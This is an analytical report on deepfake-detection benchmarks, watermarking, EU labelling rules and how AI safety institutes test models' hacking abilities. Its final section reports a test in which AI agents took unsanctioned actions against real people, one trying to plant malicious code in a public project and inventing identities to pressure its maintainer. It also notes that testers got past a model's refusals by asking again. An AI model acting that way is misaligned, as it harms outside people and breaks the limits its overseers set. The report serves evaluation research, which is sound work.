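| Material | Open detectors, original tests | Open detectors, shared media | Best after retraining | Best commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87 to 0.96 | 0.50 to 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
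| Audio | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.43 to 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.52 to 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Researchers often describe this result as a loss of about half the AUC, as *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) does. NIST's *GenAI* page on its 2026 deepfake benchmark similarly cites a fall of 45% to 50%. That wording makes the problem sound smaller than it is, because a detector that falls from 1 to 0.5 is reduced to guessing. (The published average for video, 50%, also looks too high. The individual scores give about 41%.)

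Retraining greatly improved video and audio detectors, which suggests that many had failed because they were trained on outdated fakes. Two detectors were about 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from newer generators, such as OpenAI's Sora, than on other videos. Retraining cut this gap to about 5%. Most video detectors are built to analyze faces, and retraining didn't help with changes elsewhere, such as altered objects or bodies, where the gap grew from 17% to 35%. Music, which forgers often add, lowered the accuracy of retrained audio detectors by about 18%.

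The files in the collection are probably harder to judge than those in the average post, because people tend to check files they can't judge for themselves. The audio scores also favor commercial products, because when the labelers couldn't trace a recording to its source, they called it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. The team also left out files that a detector failed to process, and the main results don't include the share of files each detector processed.

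Open image detectors later improved, as VIGINUM's 2025 test of vera.ai's algorithms showed, but the fakes the test took from this collection were at least six months old by then.

### SAFE: a video test with no released data

The SAFE challenges come closest to measuring performance on new generators. UL Research Institutes, a private safety research organization, sponsored them, and the organizers included Aptima, which had led SemaFor's testing. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection*, by Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, describes the 2025 video challenge, a sealed test that drew more than 600 submissions from 12 teams in 90 days.

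The organizers released none of the test data. Teams could upload detectors up to three times a day, but they didn't know which generators or real sources the test contained.

To make the fakes, the organizers sampled 100 real videos. An AI model picked a clear frame from each and described the scene, and ten generators each made a video from every frame and description. The fakes therefore showed much the same subjects as the real videos, so a detector couldn't succeed just by learning that fakes tend to show subjects such as fantasy landscapes. Three more generators supplied talking avatars, driving scenes and indoor workplaces, bringing the total to 1,300 synthetic videos. The 1,064 real ones came from 21 sources, including drones, lectures, wildlife cameras and footage from before the digital age.

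During the contest, teams saw separate scores for six of the 13 generators and ten of the 21 real sources, under anonymous labels. They got no feedback on the remaining generators and sources, so those are the better test of generalization.

A team from the University of Naples, which also built detectors for vera.ai, had the best overall AUC, 0.93. Politecnico di Milano was close behind with 0.92. A baseline detector trained on older video generators had 0.74. The five leading teams averaged 0.94 on the generators with feedback and 0.84 on the withheld ones. Three of them disclosed enough about their training to compare:

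| Team | Generators in training data | AUC with feedback | AUC on withheld generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naples | four, none in the test | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Milan | more than 45 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| DASH (Sungkyunkwan University) | one, Wan 2.2 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Trapeznikov and colleagues cite DASH as evidence that a detector's design matters as much as the variety of generators it is trained on. DASH's AUC of 0.81 on unseen generators is impressive for a detector trained on only one. But DASH lost 14 points between the two groups while Milan lost two, and the feedback group included Wan 2.1, a close relative of the generator DASH was trained on. Three teams are too few to be sure, but training on a variety of generators still seems to have helped.

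One technique probably explains much of the transfer. Many generators work on a compressed representation of a video, which a final component turns back into pixels, leaving faint traces. Developers can compress a real video and rebuild it with that component, producing a nearly identical copy that contains the traces. A detector trained on pairs of originals and copies can't rely on subject matter, so it has to learn the traces, which are similar across generators with similar components.

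One detector can still easily identify a new generator's output while another barely detects it. On MiniMax's Video-01, Milan scored 0.96 and DASH 0.62. All five leading teams did score at least 0.95 on Runway's Gen-4 Turbo, although they had received no feedback on it. The avatars and simulated scenes do not explain the five teams' lower average on withheld generators, which is still about 0.84 without them.

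The type of real footage also affected results unexpectedly. Milan's detector, the most consistent across generators, had an AUC of 0.49, no better than chance, when the real videos came from car dashboard cameras. It would not have helped an insurer check accident footage.

### After compression, noise and refilming

In a second task, the organizers applied 14 kinds of processing to 78 synthetic and 84 real videos from the first. Most of the changes were hard to notice by eye. These are average AUCs for the five leading teams:

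| Processing | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Added text | 0.83 |
| H.265 compression | 0.79 |
| H.264 compression | 0.77 |
| Blur | 0.74 |
| Added noise | 0.72 |
| Refilming a screen | 0.62 |

The Naples team again had the best overall AUC, but its score fell from 0.93 to 0.82. For most users, the compression results matter more than the refilming result, because social platforms routinely recompress uploads, while refilming takes some effort.

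Laundering also changed which errors the detectors made. Adding noise made them miss more fakes but did not increase false alarms. Refilming made real videos look more synthetic, which Trapeznikov and colleagues had not expected, so false alarms rose. Someone who films a genuine broadcast off a television and posts it may therefore be more likely to be wrongly accused of posting a fake.

Some of the drop may come from the design of the first task. Its synthetic videos came straight from the generators, while many of the real ones had already been through a video platform. Detectors could have used that difference to tell them apart, as MediFor's detectors may have done with social media images. The second task processed both kinds the same way, which would make the difference less useful. If detectors did rely on it in the first task, 0.82 is the fairer estimate of the best detector's performance,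 even on videos without the extra processing.

Other researchers have studied this weakness specifically. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* describes a contest with 337 participants, whose detectors were tested on unknown images degraded to varying degrees.

### Screening 100,000 videos

On unprocessed videos, the Naples detector caught 84% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the real ones. Suppose a platform ran it on 100,000 videos, 1% of them synthetic:

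| Videos | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1,000 | 840 |
| Real | 99,000 | 11,880 |

Only 840 of the 12,720 flags, or 6.6%, would be correct. On processed videos, the detector flagged 66% of fakes and 18% of real videos, which would give 660 correct flags and 17,820 wrong ones.

For half the flags to be correct while the detector still caught 840 fakes, the platform would need a threshold strict enough to cut the false alarm rate to 840/99,000, or about 0.85%. According to Trapeznikov and colleagues, no detector in the challenge could operate below a 1% false alarm rate.

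The same detector would be much more useful to a fact-checker with 100 suspicious videos, half of them fake. It would correctly flag 42 and wrongly flag six, so about 88% of its flags would be right.

### Voices

The SAFE organizers had run a similar sealed test for synthetic speech earlier in 2025, with 13 speech generators and 21 real sources. Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge*, ranked detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of real recordings correctly passed. Politecnico di Milano won all three tasks:

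| Synthetic speech | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 79% | 5% | 0.87 |
| Compressed or otherwise processed | 67% | 7% | 0.80 |
| Deliberately laundered | 39% | 8% | 0.66 |

For the last task, the organizers added car noise or an echo, or played the fakes through a speaker and recorded them again. They chose the methods that most reduced the performance of existing detectors, so 39% is closer to a worst case than to an average, though a forger could re-record a fake with only a loudspeaker and a phone.

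The organizers processed only the fakes, which limits what the test can show about false alarms. Milan's detector did better on fakes that had passed through some neural codecs, programs that use AI to compress sound. Its balanced accuracy was 0.92 with one codec and 0.95 with another. These codecs resemble the last stage of many speech generators, so they probably added the traces the detector picks up. If a phone service used such a codec for ordinary calls, it might add the same traces to real voices.

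The false alarm rate of 5% was also an average over very different recordings. Judging by its score, Milan's rate on a collection of Arabic speech was about 55%. This was the only Arabic source, so the recording conditions may explain the errors, rather than the language.

SemaFor's detectors performed fairly well in this competition. The organizers set the difficulty of the first task so that two of the program's detectors each had a balanced accuracy of 0.83, and only Milan's entry beat them.

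### Learning from scores alone

The audio challenge gives one reason to doubt that this progress would carry over to a new generator. No team's first submission reached a balanced accuracy of 0.65, and Milan's scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. Milan reached 0.87 by submitting repeatedly and adjusting to the scores. Some first entries may have been quick tests of the upload system, but outside a contest nobody supplies scores to adjust to.

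However, most of the improvement carried over to the withheld generators. Milan's balanced accuracy averaged about 0.91 on the generators with feedback and about 0.82 on the withheld ones. That is a real loss, but a detector fitted only to the leaderboard would have done far worse, as the Deepfake Detection Challenge showed.

NIST's GenAI program tested how detectors perform when generators adapt too. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes the program's 2024 pilot, in which some teams wrote software to summarize sets of articles and others built detectors to distinguish those summaries from human ones. NIST tested the detectors in three rounds, the last with 1,683 summaries.

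In the last round, one detector distinguished machine-written summaries from human ones almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99 against 26 generator entries, including GPT-4. But another detector had an AUC of 0.008 against a single entry, which means it rated the machine's summary as more human than the human-written one in more than 99% of comparisons. Some generators fooled most of the detectors.

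Iyer and colleagues conclude that detectors improved, since the share of AUCs near 1 grew from round to round. That is plausible, but the scores could have risen for other reasons. The number of outside detector teams fell from 11 to eight to six, so weaker teams may have left, and the later test sets reused material from earlier ones.

*2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot) Evaluation Plan for Image Discriminators*, by Awad, Iyer and colleagues, sets out a pilot test of detectors of AI-generated images. But on the program's page, NIST lists results only for text and still describes new image and audio challenges as "upcoming".

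### Edited photographs

Detecting altered regions in real photographs, MediFor's original subject, is a separate problem from detecting fully synthetic media. UL Research Institutes held a SAFE challenge on image edits for a workshop in early 2026, again running submitted detectors on private data. Politecnico di Milano's *ISPL-Realynx Ranks First Across All Tasks in SAFE 2026 Image Forensics Challenge* (2026) reports that the university's team won at detecting edits, identifying their type and locating them. It gives no scores, and first place is little evidence that the winner was accurate enough to use.

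*Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (2026) offers a more revealing test of localization. It uses 500 pairs of AI edits, each with one edit that looks plausible and one meant to look wrong. On the 372 pairs where the intended oddity was visible, all nine localization systems marked the edit meant to look wrong more accurately than the plausible one. On the other 128 pairs, only three systems did.

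ObjectFormer shows the pattern clearly. Its score is the area shared by its mask and the correct mask, divided by the total area the two cover. It scored 0.22 on odd edits and 0.14 on plausible ones when the oddity was visible, but 0.15 and 0.19 when the oddity was not visible. These systems apparently respond partly to things that seem out of place rather than to traces of editing. If so, they share the weakness of SemaFor's search for semantic errors.

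### Marking media at the source

If detectors can't reliably recognize synthetic media, generators could mark their output instead, and cameras could certify theirs. The two main methods are provenance records and watermarks. A provenance record is a signed history, attached to the file, in which a camera or editing program logs each step. Software can check whether anyone has changed the file without updating the record, but the record is lost if a platform strips attached data or someone takes a screenshot. A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels, sound or words, so it can survive some copying.

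Watermarks can have far fewer false alarms than detectors. Suppose a text generator uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two equal lists at every step, and picks from the favored list 75% of the time. A marked text of 200 words will contain about 150 favored words. Other text will contain about 100, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 7$$

If the checker requires at least 135 favored words, fewer than one in a million unmarked texts will pass, assuming the words behave like independent coin flips. But if someone rewrites 60% of a marked text, the expected count falls to 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 100, or 120, and the checker misses it.

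Marks that generators add to their output work best when the generator's maker cooperates and nobody tries to remove them. A user who runs an open-weight model can often switch the marking off, so the absence of a mark doesn't show that a file is authentic. A provenance record from a camera is better evidence, though a camera will also sign a photo of a screen showing a fake image. Neither method can show that real footage has been presented in a misleading context.

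Marking synthetic videos could make a detector's flags on unmarked videos even less reliable. Suppose that marks identified 900 of the 1,000 synthetic videos in the earlier example. The detector would catch 84 of the other 100 but still flag 11,880 real videos, so only 0.7% of its flags would be correct. A platform would find many more fakes overall, but many real videos would also need trustworthy records to reduce the false alarms.

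Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), which simplified parts of the act, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December, a deadline that has just passed. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). A ban on systems that make intimate images of people without their consent also took effect on 2 December.

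Organizations that use AI to create deepfakes, or text on matters of public interest, must disclose that they did so. The law firm Cobalt notes that nobody has to mark content already circulating before 2 August, so a large stock of unmarked fakes will remain. Media companies are exempt from disclosure if they review material before publication and take editorial responsibility for it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

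That voluntary code gives companies a recognized way to comply. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports that about 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July. In August, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) covered Anthropic's plans for marking text from its Claude models.

A machine-readable mark is of little use to someone who cannot read it. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, points out that a provider can fully comply while a person who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. Platforms and newsrooms will need access to the checking software and data on how often it fails on compressed or refilmed copies. NIST scheduled a challenge for October 2026 to test how well systems embed and detect image watermarks.

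## How program design shaped the research

Funders decided how to score researchers, which tasks to offer, how often to test, who would make the fakes and what teams had to deliver. MediFor's final tests, in 2020, offer the best evidence of what research these choices encouraged, because NIST ran many tasks at once and published which teams entered each. Comparing the tasks with each other, and with benchmarks that no government paid for, helps separate the effects of program design from those of difficulty, though the results can't show what the same teams would have done under other rules.

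### A high AUC with few fakes caught

Purdue and Politecnico di Milano built the best 2020 detector that analyzed only the video itself. Fiscus and colleagues report an AUC of 0.921 for it, compared with 0.81 for the same partnership's image detector. But at a false alarm rate of 5%, the video detector caught only 26.9% of the fakes, while the image detector caught 43.6%.

The AUC averages the detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%. Rates up to 5% cover a twentieth of that range, and the video detector can have gained at most 0.05 × 0.269 there, or about 0.013. The rest of its AUC must come from the other 95% of the range, where its average detection rate was therefore at least

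$$\frac{0.921 - 0.013}{0.95} \approx 96\%$$

The detector distinguished most authentic videos from fakes very well, but it rated about 5% of the authentic videos as more suspicious than 73% of the fakes. Those videos would make the detector nearly useless to anyone who can tolerate only a few false alarms. A team trying to raise its AUC has much less reason to care about them, since even perfect performance at false alarm rates below 5% contributes at most 0.05 to the AUC.

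The choice of measure can also change the winner. On blurred images, Honeywell's best detector had an AUC of 0.802 and caught 19.1% of the fakes at a false alarm rate of 5%. One of Mayachitra's had an AUC of only 0.771 but caught 29.3%. NIST published both measures, though it usually singled out the system with the highest AUC. For SemaFor, DARPA set targets at fixed false alarm rates instead. Turek also asked the teams for calibrated scores, meaning that about 80% of items scored 0.8 should be fake.

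A system earns no extra credit in an overall score for using an unusual kind of evidence. In GovCIO Media's *DARPA Tackles Deepfakes With AI*, Turek described three levels of checking: whether the pixels are consistent, whether the scene obeys the laws of physics, and whether outside information contradicts it. A physical check might test whether a moving boat leaves a realistic wake. But the labels of the leading 2020 entries suggest that those entries relied on traces left by software and cameras. The labels include "qmatrix" (probably a reference to JPEG compression settings), "codec" and "noiseprint".

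These methods may simply have worked best. Opt-in scoring also gave specialized detectors some protection. Still, a physical check that was mediocre overall would have ranked low even if it caught fakes that everything else missed and so could have improved a combined system.

### Evidence from the packaging

Two teams also entered a version of the video test that allowed file metadata. A detector from the University of Florence had an AUC of 0.987 and caught 93.9% of the fakes at a false alarm rate of 5%. Its label doesn't identify the method, but Florence researchers developed a likely candidate with DARPA funding. *Efficient video integrity analysis through container characterization* (Yang, Baracchi and colleagues, 2021) describes software that examines the structure of the file and ignores the pictures.

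A video file is a container of labeled boxes that hold the pictures, the sound and the instructions for playing them. Some boxes contain other boxes. Cameras and editing programs follow a common standard but fill in the details differently.

The software counts how often each box and field occurs in a file, then discards those that are about equally common in every type of file. For example, it keeps a field found in 90% of edited files and 3% of originals, a ratio of 30, but discards one found in 60% of both, a ratio of 1. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions learned from labeled examples, then classifies the file. The tree needed only one question, about whether a particular field was present, to recognize iPhone videos whose dates someone had changed with the program ExifTool.

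Yang and colleagues tested the method on 136 original and 1,224 edited videos from 34 phones, each time leaving one phone out of the training data. Its balanced accuracy was 98.5%. It failed only on the one Sony phone, where it did no better than guessing.

Re-uploading a video weakens the evidence. Yang and colleagues posted the original and edited videos on four platforms and then downloaded them. Balanced accuracy fell to 80% on TikTok, 79% on Weibo, 76% on Facebook and 60% on YouTube. These figures may be too high, because balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two classes, and the published Facebook accuracies of 40% and 86% average 63%, not 76%. The platforms convert uploads and largely rebuild the container, and the team concluded that the method could not authenticate such videos.

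It could still identify the platform every time. In MediFor, that ability might have inflated video scores in the same way as image scores, because NIST compared laundered fakes with unaltered videos. The Florence test was fairer because the team uploaded both original and edited videos.

Researchers at Purdue and Milan had also found that they could detect fake videos without analyzing pixels. In *We Need No Pixels*, Güera, Baireddy and colleagues (2019) trained simple classifiers on the technical data needed to play a video, such as its bit rate and compression profile. On 1,097 MediFor videos, their best AUC was 0.984, and training on only 68 videos worked as well as training on hundreds. This suggests that MediFor's fakes shared a few very regular file features. When Yang and colleagues ran the same method on their own collection, its balanced accuracy was only 67%. AUC and balanced accuracy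 are different measures, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the MediFor videos were unusually easy for this kind of detector.

Both methods need few resources and are useful for catching careless forgers. But they detect only that someone has edited or resaved a file, which newsrooms also do when they trim genuine footage. MediFor counted any manipulation as a target, so this limitation did not lower the methods' scores.

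### The menu of tasks

MediFor offered much more than general detection, but most teams entered only a few of the tasks:

| Task in 2020 | What the software received | Teams | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detection | one image | 12 | AUC 0.814 |
| Video detection | one video | 9 | AUC 0.921 without metadata |
| Image localization | one image | 8 | MCC 0.247 |
| Finding the altered part of a video's timeline | one video | 7 | MCC 0.003 |
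| Camera verification for images | an image and samples from a camera | 2 | AUC 0.872 |
| Event verification | an image and pictures of an event | 1 | AUC 0.909 |
| Splice detection | two images | 1 | AUC 0.603 |

Difficulty is a poor explanation for this pattern, though splice detection was hard and that may have discouraged teams. Seven teams entered the video timeline task, even though the best system was practically no better than marking frames at random. Only one team entered event verification, the task of deciding whether a picture shows a particular event, such as Hurricane Katrina or the Berlin Marathon, and that team did well.

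The material that the software needed is a better predictor of how many teams took part in a task. Every task in the table that used a single file had at least seven teams. Those that required more had one or two, except the provenance tasks, which required a search through two million images and had three. A team with an image detector can often adapt it to mark suspicious regions, but recognizing events takes a different system. Contracts probably mattered too, because DARPA hired teams for particular proposals.

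The number of teams also overstates the variety of approaches. The 12 image detection teams came from seven lead organizations, and Mayachitra alone submitted 34 detectors.

The neglected tasks may have been close to the program's original purpose. UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland, reports that David Doermann started MediFor in response to a growing number of images and videos from terrorist organizations. An intelligence analyst with such a video would want to know which camera recorded it and what event it shows. DARPA offered tasks on both questions, but they attracted few teams.

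The mix of fakes in each test also affected which kinds teams had an incentive to detect. *OpenMFC 2021 Workshop NIST Talk Overview* (Lee, Guan and colleagues, 2021) counts 5,750 manipulated images in the 2019 test. Of these, 530 involved a GAN, and only 22 had a manipulated face. Missing all 22 would lower a detector's AUC by at most 0.004. In the video test, 11 of 369 fakes involved a GAN.

The press presented MediFor as an answer to deepfakes, but a team could ignore deepfakes and lose little of its overall score. NIST did create a separate GAN test in 2018, with 1,340 images and 118 videos, where teams working on the problem could show their results. SemaFor divided its evaluation much further, into the 111 tasks that Cassani and Bautista report. Reporting results separately makes a weakness harder to hide in an average, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will work on it.

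### New tests every year

NIST's yearly rounds made it harder to succeed by learning one set of images. In *NIST Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC)*, Guan, Ghorbanian and colleagues argue that recurring evaluations track a changing technology better than one-time tests do.

Events after MediFor support their argument. NIST opened its tests to the public as OpenMFC, without paying participants, and reused the 2019 images. The best public team had an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.87 for the best MediFor system in 2019. At least one team had trained on the 2019 images (Lee and colleagues compared its results with and without them), so direct preparation for the test may explain much of the improvement. The best public score for localization, or finding the edited part of an image, was 0.055, compared with 0.224 in 2019. If detectors had become almost perfect at recognizing edited images,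 one would expect them to have improved at locating the edits too. NIST's rules for the next round advised against training on data from its earlier tests.

As with images, fresh data made progress on video harder to measure. In 2019 the best video detector, with or without metadata, had an AUC of 0.999 and caught 99.7% of the fakes at a false alarm rate of 5%. The 2020 figures were 0.987 and 93.9%. The newer videos were more complex, so the decline doesn't show that detectors got worse.

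Frequent deadlines may also have encouraged teams to retrain existing methods instead of trying slower, riskier ideas. Güera and colleagues, for instance, trained on MediFor videos from 2017 and 2018 and tested on later ones from the same series. SemaFor planned an evaluation every eight months, which left even less time between rounds. Because teams rarely leave a public record of the ideas they abandon, this effect is plausible but unproven.

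### Paying other teams to make the fakes

MediFor's use of separate data producers also aimed to push developers out of their comfort zone, according to Lee and colleagues.

Christye Sisson, a professor of photographic sciences, led the work at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), one of the data producers. RIT describes the project as lasting three years. In an essay republished by State of Digital Publishing, Sisson recalls playing "the role of the bad guy" and inventing increasingly convincing fakes to challenge the detector teams. But Marketplace's *Do fake images need to look convincing to be convincing* (2019) reports that the group came to suspect it didn't need to work so hard to fool people.

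Walter Scheirer, a media forensics expert at the University of Notre Dame, also found a gap between expected and actual fakes. In To the Best of Our Knowledge's *Stop worrying about deepfakes*, he recounts sending students to look for AI-doctored videos online. They came back with "memes all the way down". Skilled data producers made the detectors' test demanding, but their work did not necessarily resemble what analysts would see most often.

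Separate production also changed who worked on attacks. In the 2000s, Fridrich's group at Binghamton both forged camera fingerprints and developed a test to expose the forgeries. MediFor largely gave the attacker's job to the data producers. In the 2019 image test, 5,055 of the 5,750 fakes, or 88%, included some technique for hiding their processing history. *Deepfakes* (Mehrotra, 2020), a public records request, sought copies of the deepfakes that the University of Colorado Denver had made for the program.

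This arrangement exposed every detector to counter-forensics, but it gave developers less reason to attack their own methods. Some developers still published their detectors' weaknesses. Güera and colleagues warned that re-encoding a video might defeat their detector. They also worried that someone could use it to identify journalists or confidential informants from anonymous videos. They next planned to write software that would remove revealing data from video files, which would protect sources but also remove the evidence their detector used.

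SemaFor kept a separate group of teams to study attacks. Turek wanted them to collect the latest techniques for making fakes, write threat models and set problems for the detector teams at joint workshops. He also asked the evaluator to find and break accidental correlations in the test data. Such correlations had probably helped MediFor's detectors.

### Promising a deliverable

A European consortium could meet its obligations by delivering a tool of unknown accuracy, such as vera.ai's deepfake video detector. REWIND's datasets are also consistent with this incentive to deliver tools, since most of them served a particular tool.

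However, deliverables gave the partners time for work that detection scores don't measure, such as making the plugin's results easier to read. The obligation to deliver also didn't mean that every tool had to be put into use, since vera.ai withheld its voice detector.

The plugin has a large audience, so this emphasis on usable software seems to have worked, whereas DARPA was still looking for commercial uses for its tools in 2025. The comparison is a little unfair to DARPA, because a free browser plugin has an obvious public audience and intelligence agencies seldom reveal which tools they use. The European consortia also included news organizations, which may have mattered more than the list of deliverables.

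### Similar habits without government money

Privately funded benchmarks mostly share the government programs' concentration on simple detection tasks and overall scores, which suggests that the programs didn't cause it. Teams in Meta's 2020 challenge also had to judge whether a single video was fake, and Meta ranked them on one overall measure.

OpenMFC was publicly run but did not pay its participants. For its first round, NIST kept only tasks in which a system judges a single image or video. Lee and colleagues list the difficulty of participating among the problems with MediFor's broader design. In 2021 NIST brought back splice detection in a simpler form, with one image instead of two, partly to make it easy for students to take part. Ease of entry seems to have influenced the choice of tasks whether or not teams were paid.

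The privately sponsored SAFE video test of 2025 provides clearer evidence that a scoring rule affects behavior. Trapeznikov and colleagues explain that each detector had to label every video "real" or "generated", and that the final ranking used balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to real and synthetic videos. Many submissions had similar error rates on both types. That balance is sensible for winning the contest but poorly suited to a platform where nearly all videos are real.

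A threshold is easy to change afterward, so this effect is less serious than the effect of a scoring rule that shapes years of research. The evidence that scoring rules had such a lasting effect is weaker. Program design clearly affected which cues worked and how teams tuned their detectors. The teams' preference for single-file detection probably came more from convenience, since it also appears in contests with very different sponsors.

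### Expertise that outlasted the programs

Some groups stayed in the field through several programs. Politecnico di Milano coordinated REWIND, worked with Purdue in MediFor and supplied a detector for SemaFor's StyleGAN3 test. The University of Naples worked with the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) in MediFor. In his slides, Turek credits Naples and ISI with a network that finds edits by extracting a noise fingerprint from an image. ISI's "noiseprint" system, probably based on the same work, had the best localization score in 2020. Naples later built detectors for vera.ai.

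These two groups had the highest AUCs on unprocessed videos in the 2025 SAFE test. Their skills evidently carried over to new problems. Milan had done well in MediFor with compression and file data, but SAFE's organizers designed their test so that detectors could not rely on metadata or file formats. Expertise in testing also lasted, as Drexel University, one of MediFor's data producers, helped organize SAFE and supplied its baseline detector.

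It is harder to say how much of this success came from the funding. Milan was already strong enough to lead a European consortium before MediFor began, and funders naturally choose capable groups. A team from Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, which was not among the entrants in MediFor's 2020 tests, came close to both in SAFE:

| Team | Balanced accuracy, unprocessed videos | Balanced accuracy, processed videos |
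|---|---|---|
| Naples | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Milan | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| DASH (Sungkyunkwan) | 0.84 | 0.73 |

DASH was only two points behind Naples on unprocessed videos and beat Milan on processed ones. A group could therefore build a competitive detector without taking part in MediFor. The programs probably helped good groups keep working as the technology changed. Milan's work from REWIND to SAFE spanned 14 years, much longer than any single grant, and depended on both European and American public money.

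## How AI safety institutes test models, compared with forensic tests

Unlike DARPA with its MediFor teams, AI safety institutes don't pay the companies whose models they test and often can't compel them to take part. The two kinds of test are still similar enough to compare part by part, and a British study of AI models' hacking ability shows most of the steps.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models, which people can use only through their developers' systems. The lag between open-weight and closed models is roughly the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar abilities and remove its safeguards.

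### Access and the model version

AISI didn't need permission to test the open models or use their developers' servers, because the weights were public. Testing a closed model before release requires an agreement with its developer. The American institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 CAISI reported completing more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements cover testing in classified settings.

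Testers can receive more than a finished model. Anthropic said in 2025 that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

Test results can depend on the exact version of a model. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. AISI then received a newer version of the model, which succeeded in six of ten, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would get at least six of the nine total successes about 18% of the time by chance.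 But the newer version also solved a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had solved, so the first test alone would have led readers to underrate Mythos Preview.

When a model's weights are open, other laboratories can rerun a test on exactly the same version years later, as NIST could with detectors packaged in containers.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to draw out a model's full ability. In MediFor, the developers did this themselves, since each team tuned its own detector and wanted a high score. An institute has to do it for a model someone else built, and several of its choices affect the result.

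AISI first has to deal with a model's safeguards. Closed models may refuse harmful requests, and separate filters called classifiers may block them. Developers can disable these safeguards for a trusted tester. One open model, V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, and AISI got around this by asking again a few times.

The evaluator also limits the number of tokens (word fragments) that a model can read and write. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on short tasks and 100 million on simulated networks. AISI explains that it deliberately set the smaller limit low because the best models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate the measure it uses to track progress. The limit makes models comparable, but the results understate what an attacker with more money could do.

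The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model succeeds at a task one time in five. Its average success rate is 20%, but an attacker who can try five times, with independent attempts, will succeed at least once with a probability of

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^5 \approx 67\%$$

Finally, the evaluator decides which tools the model gets. AISI often allowed internet access because real attackers have it. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a July 2026 test of seven models in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in ten of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept the code.

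Forensic evaluators faced no comparable risk, because a detector that failed in NIST's containers could do little more than crash. AISI now plans to justify internet access case by case and to monitor tests as they run. But tighter restrictions could make a model look less capable than it would be when used by an attacker.

AISI made no special effort to optimize the open models in its comparison and concluded that it had probably underestimated them slightly. The real gap may therefore be a little smaller than the published one.

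### From 70 tasks to a gap in months

For the first part of the comparison, AISI chose 70 short tasks from a suite of 96 so that it could compare the results with older ones. Eighteen suit people with technical skills but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices, 19 suit practitioners and eight suit experts. In each task, the model has to find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers, so checking the answer is simple. Each model attempts every task five times, making 350 attempts in total. Solving one more of the eight expert tasks on every attempt would raise a model's expert score by 12.5 percentage points.

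The second part relied mainly on The Last Ones, a test with 32 steps across about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Each model usually had ten runs, and its score was the average number of steps it completed per run.

To express the gap in months, AISI looked for closed models with similar scores and compared release dates:

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
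|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | similar to Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | similar to Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| The Last Ones | similar to Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of a 100-million-token run | about $46 | $1.19 |

The published gap of four to seven months therefore combines differing results from two kinds of test, and is not a margin of error. It also doesn't fit V4-Pro's result on the simulated network. V4-Pro did worse there than a seven-month-old model that was itself behind the best of its time, so its lag was probably longer than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulations. The claim that the gap has narrowed is hard for outsiders to check because it depends on internal tests from 2025.

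AISI gave the models equal numbers of tokens, but an attacker may care more about cost. A run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, which would pay for 71 runs with V4-Pro. Extra runs help if failures are partly due to chance, but not if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

### Who holds the test, and who sees the results

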